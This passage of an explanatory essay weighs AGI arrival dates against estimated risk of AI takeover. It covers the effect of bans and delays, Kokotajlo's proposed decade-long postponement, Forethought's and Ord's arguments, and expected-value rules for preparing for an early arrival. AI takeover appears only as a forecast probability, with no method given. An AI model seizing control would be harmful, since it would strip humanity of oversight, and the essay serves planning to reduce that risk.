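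(0.5 × 10% + 0.15 × 40%) / 0.65 ≈ 17%

This is still well below the 30% for an arrival in 2030, but the bans have raised the total risk from 20% to 21.5%. If researchers had instead used the extra years to reduce the risk in the delayed cases to 15%, the total would have fallen to just under 18%.

Kokotajlo now recommends a long delay, which is consistent with his earlier warning because he wants to avoid that kind of ban. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes his "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an August 2026 account of the plan, development would continue openly but more slowly, with time to work on alignment, and the economy might still double every year. Whether this would be safer than no delay depends on both governments keeping the agreement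 and on researchers using the decade well.

If AGI arrives early, takeoff might instead be slower, because the hardware overhang would be smaller. Davidson's estimates favour Forethought's view that early AGI goes with a fast takeoff. But his calculation is about how hard AGI is to build, so it doesn't show what would happen if governments delayed AGI.

Early AGI could also be safer because developers train today's models on human writing, which may make it easier to teach them human values than it would be with AI that learned only by winning games. Developers building AGI in 2045 might use a more dangerous method. Forethought still thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower if AGI arrives later, but calls its note rough and has limited confidence in it.

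For the same reason, forecasters should apply the formula at the start of this section carefully. If a forecaster moves AGI from 2040 to 2030 because AI research has proved easier to automate than she expected, she should change her estimate of the risk in each period as well as the probability that AGI arrives then. Lifland's 55% risk estimate for AGI in the 2030s, for instance, is an average over many possible reasons for AGI to arrive then, and she may now have ruled out the safer ones.

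### When to plan for an early date

People who have to prepare for AGI need to plan for more than the median date. In March 2026, Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a single date leaves out most of what forecasters believe. He used Kokotajlo's forecast at the time to work out the chance that AI as good as top human experts at nearly all mental tasks would arrive in each US presidential term. The chance was 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

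A 10% chance of early arrival should be enough to justify preparing when the preparation costs little compared with the harm it could prevent, and would come too late if it started after AGI arrived. Suppose a government could write an emergency plan at a cost of one unit, and the plan would prevent 30 units of harm if AGI arrived within two years. If the chance of that arrival is 10%, the plan's expected benefit is three units, so the government should write it even if its median forecast for AGI is 2040. Ord compares officials who ignore the chance of an early arrival to a mayor who hears that a volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

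The calculation is different if preparing for an early date uses up people or money that would be needed later. Suppose a team thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving around 2035, and has to choose which date to prepare for. It should choose 2027 only if its work would do more than five times as much good if AGI arrived then as it would if AGI arrived around 2035. If the team could reduce the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points in 2027 and one point in 2035, the expected reductions would be 0.3 and 0.5 points, so it should choose 2035. If it could reduce the risk by six points in 2027, the expected reduction would be 0.6 points, so it should choose 2027.

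Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Its two forecasters roughly estimated that, without a takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027. One reason is that a small group would be less likely to seize power. That difference in value would raise the team's threshold from 5 times to between 6.5 and 7.5 times. The forecasters admit that on a different day they might have ranked the dates in the opposite order.

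They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers should often concentrate on the next few years, when few others can do the work. Funders may do better to prepare for an arrival around 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend large sums well.

Some projects are worth starting even though they can't help if AGI arrives early. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so that risk reduces the expected value of writing a book by only about 20%. When the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August, Ord's median date was still 2038, although he couldn't rule out an arrival within nine months.

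Plans that depend on an early date can also do damage if AGI hasn't arrived by then. An organisation that spent all its money by 2028 would have nothing left for the 2030s, and one that announced AGI was certain by 2028 might lose the public's trust. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may focus too much on one, and should put more effort into slower projects such as training students and founding new fields of research.
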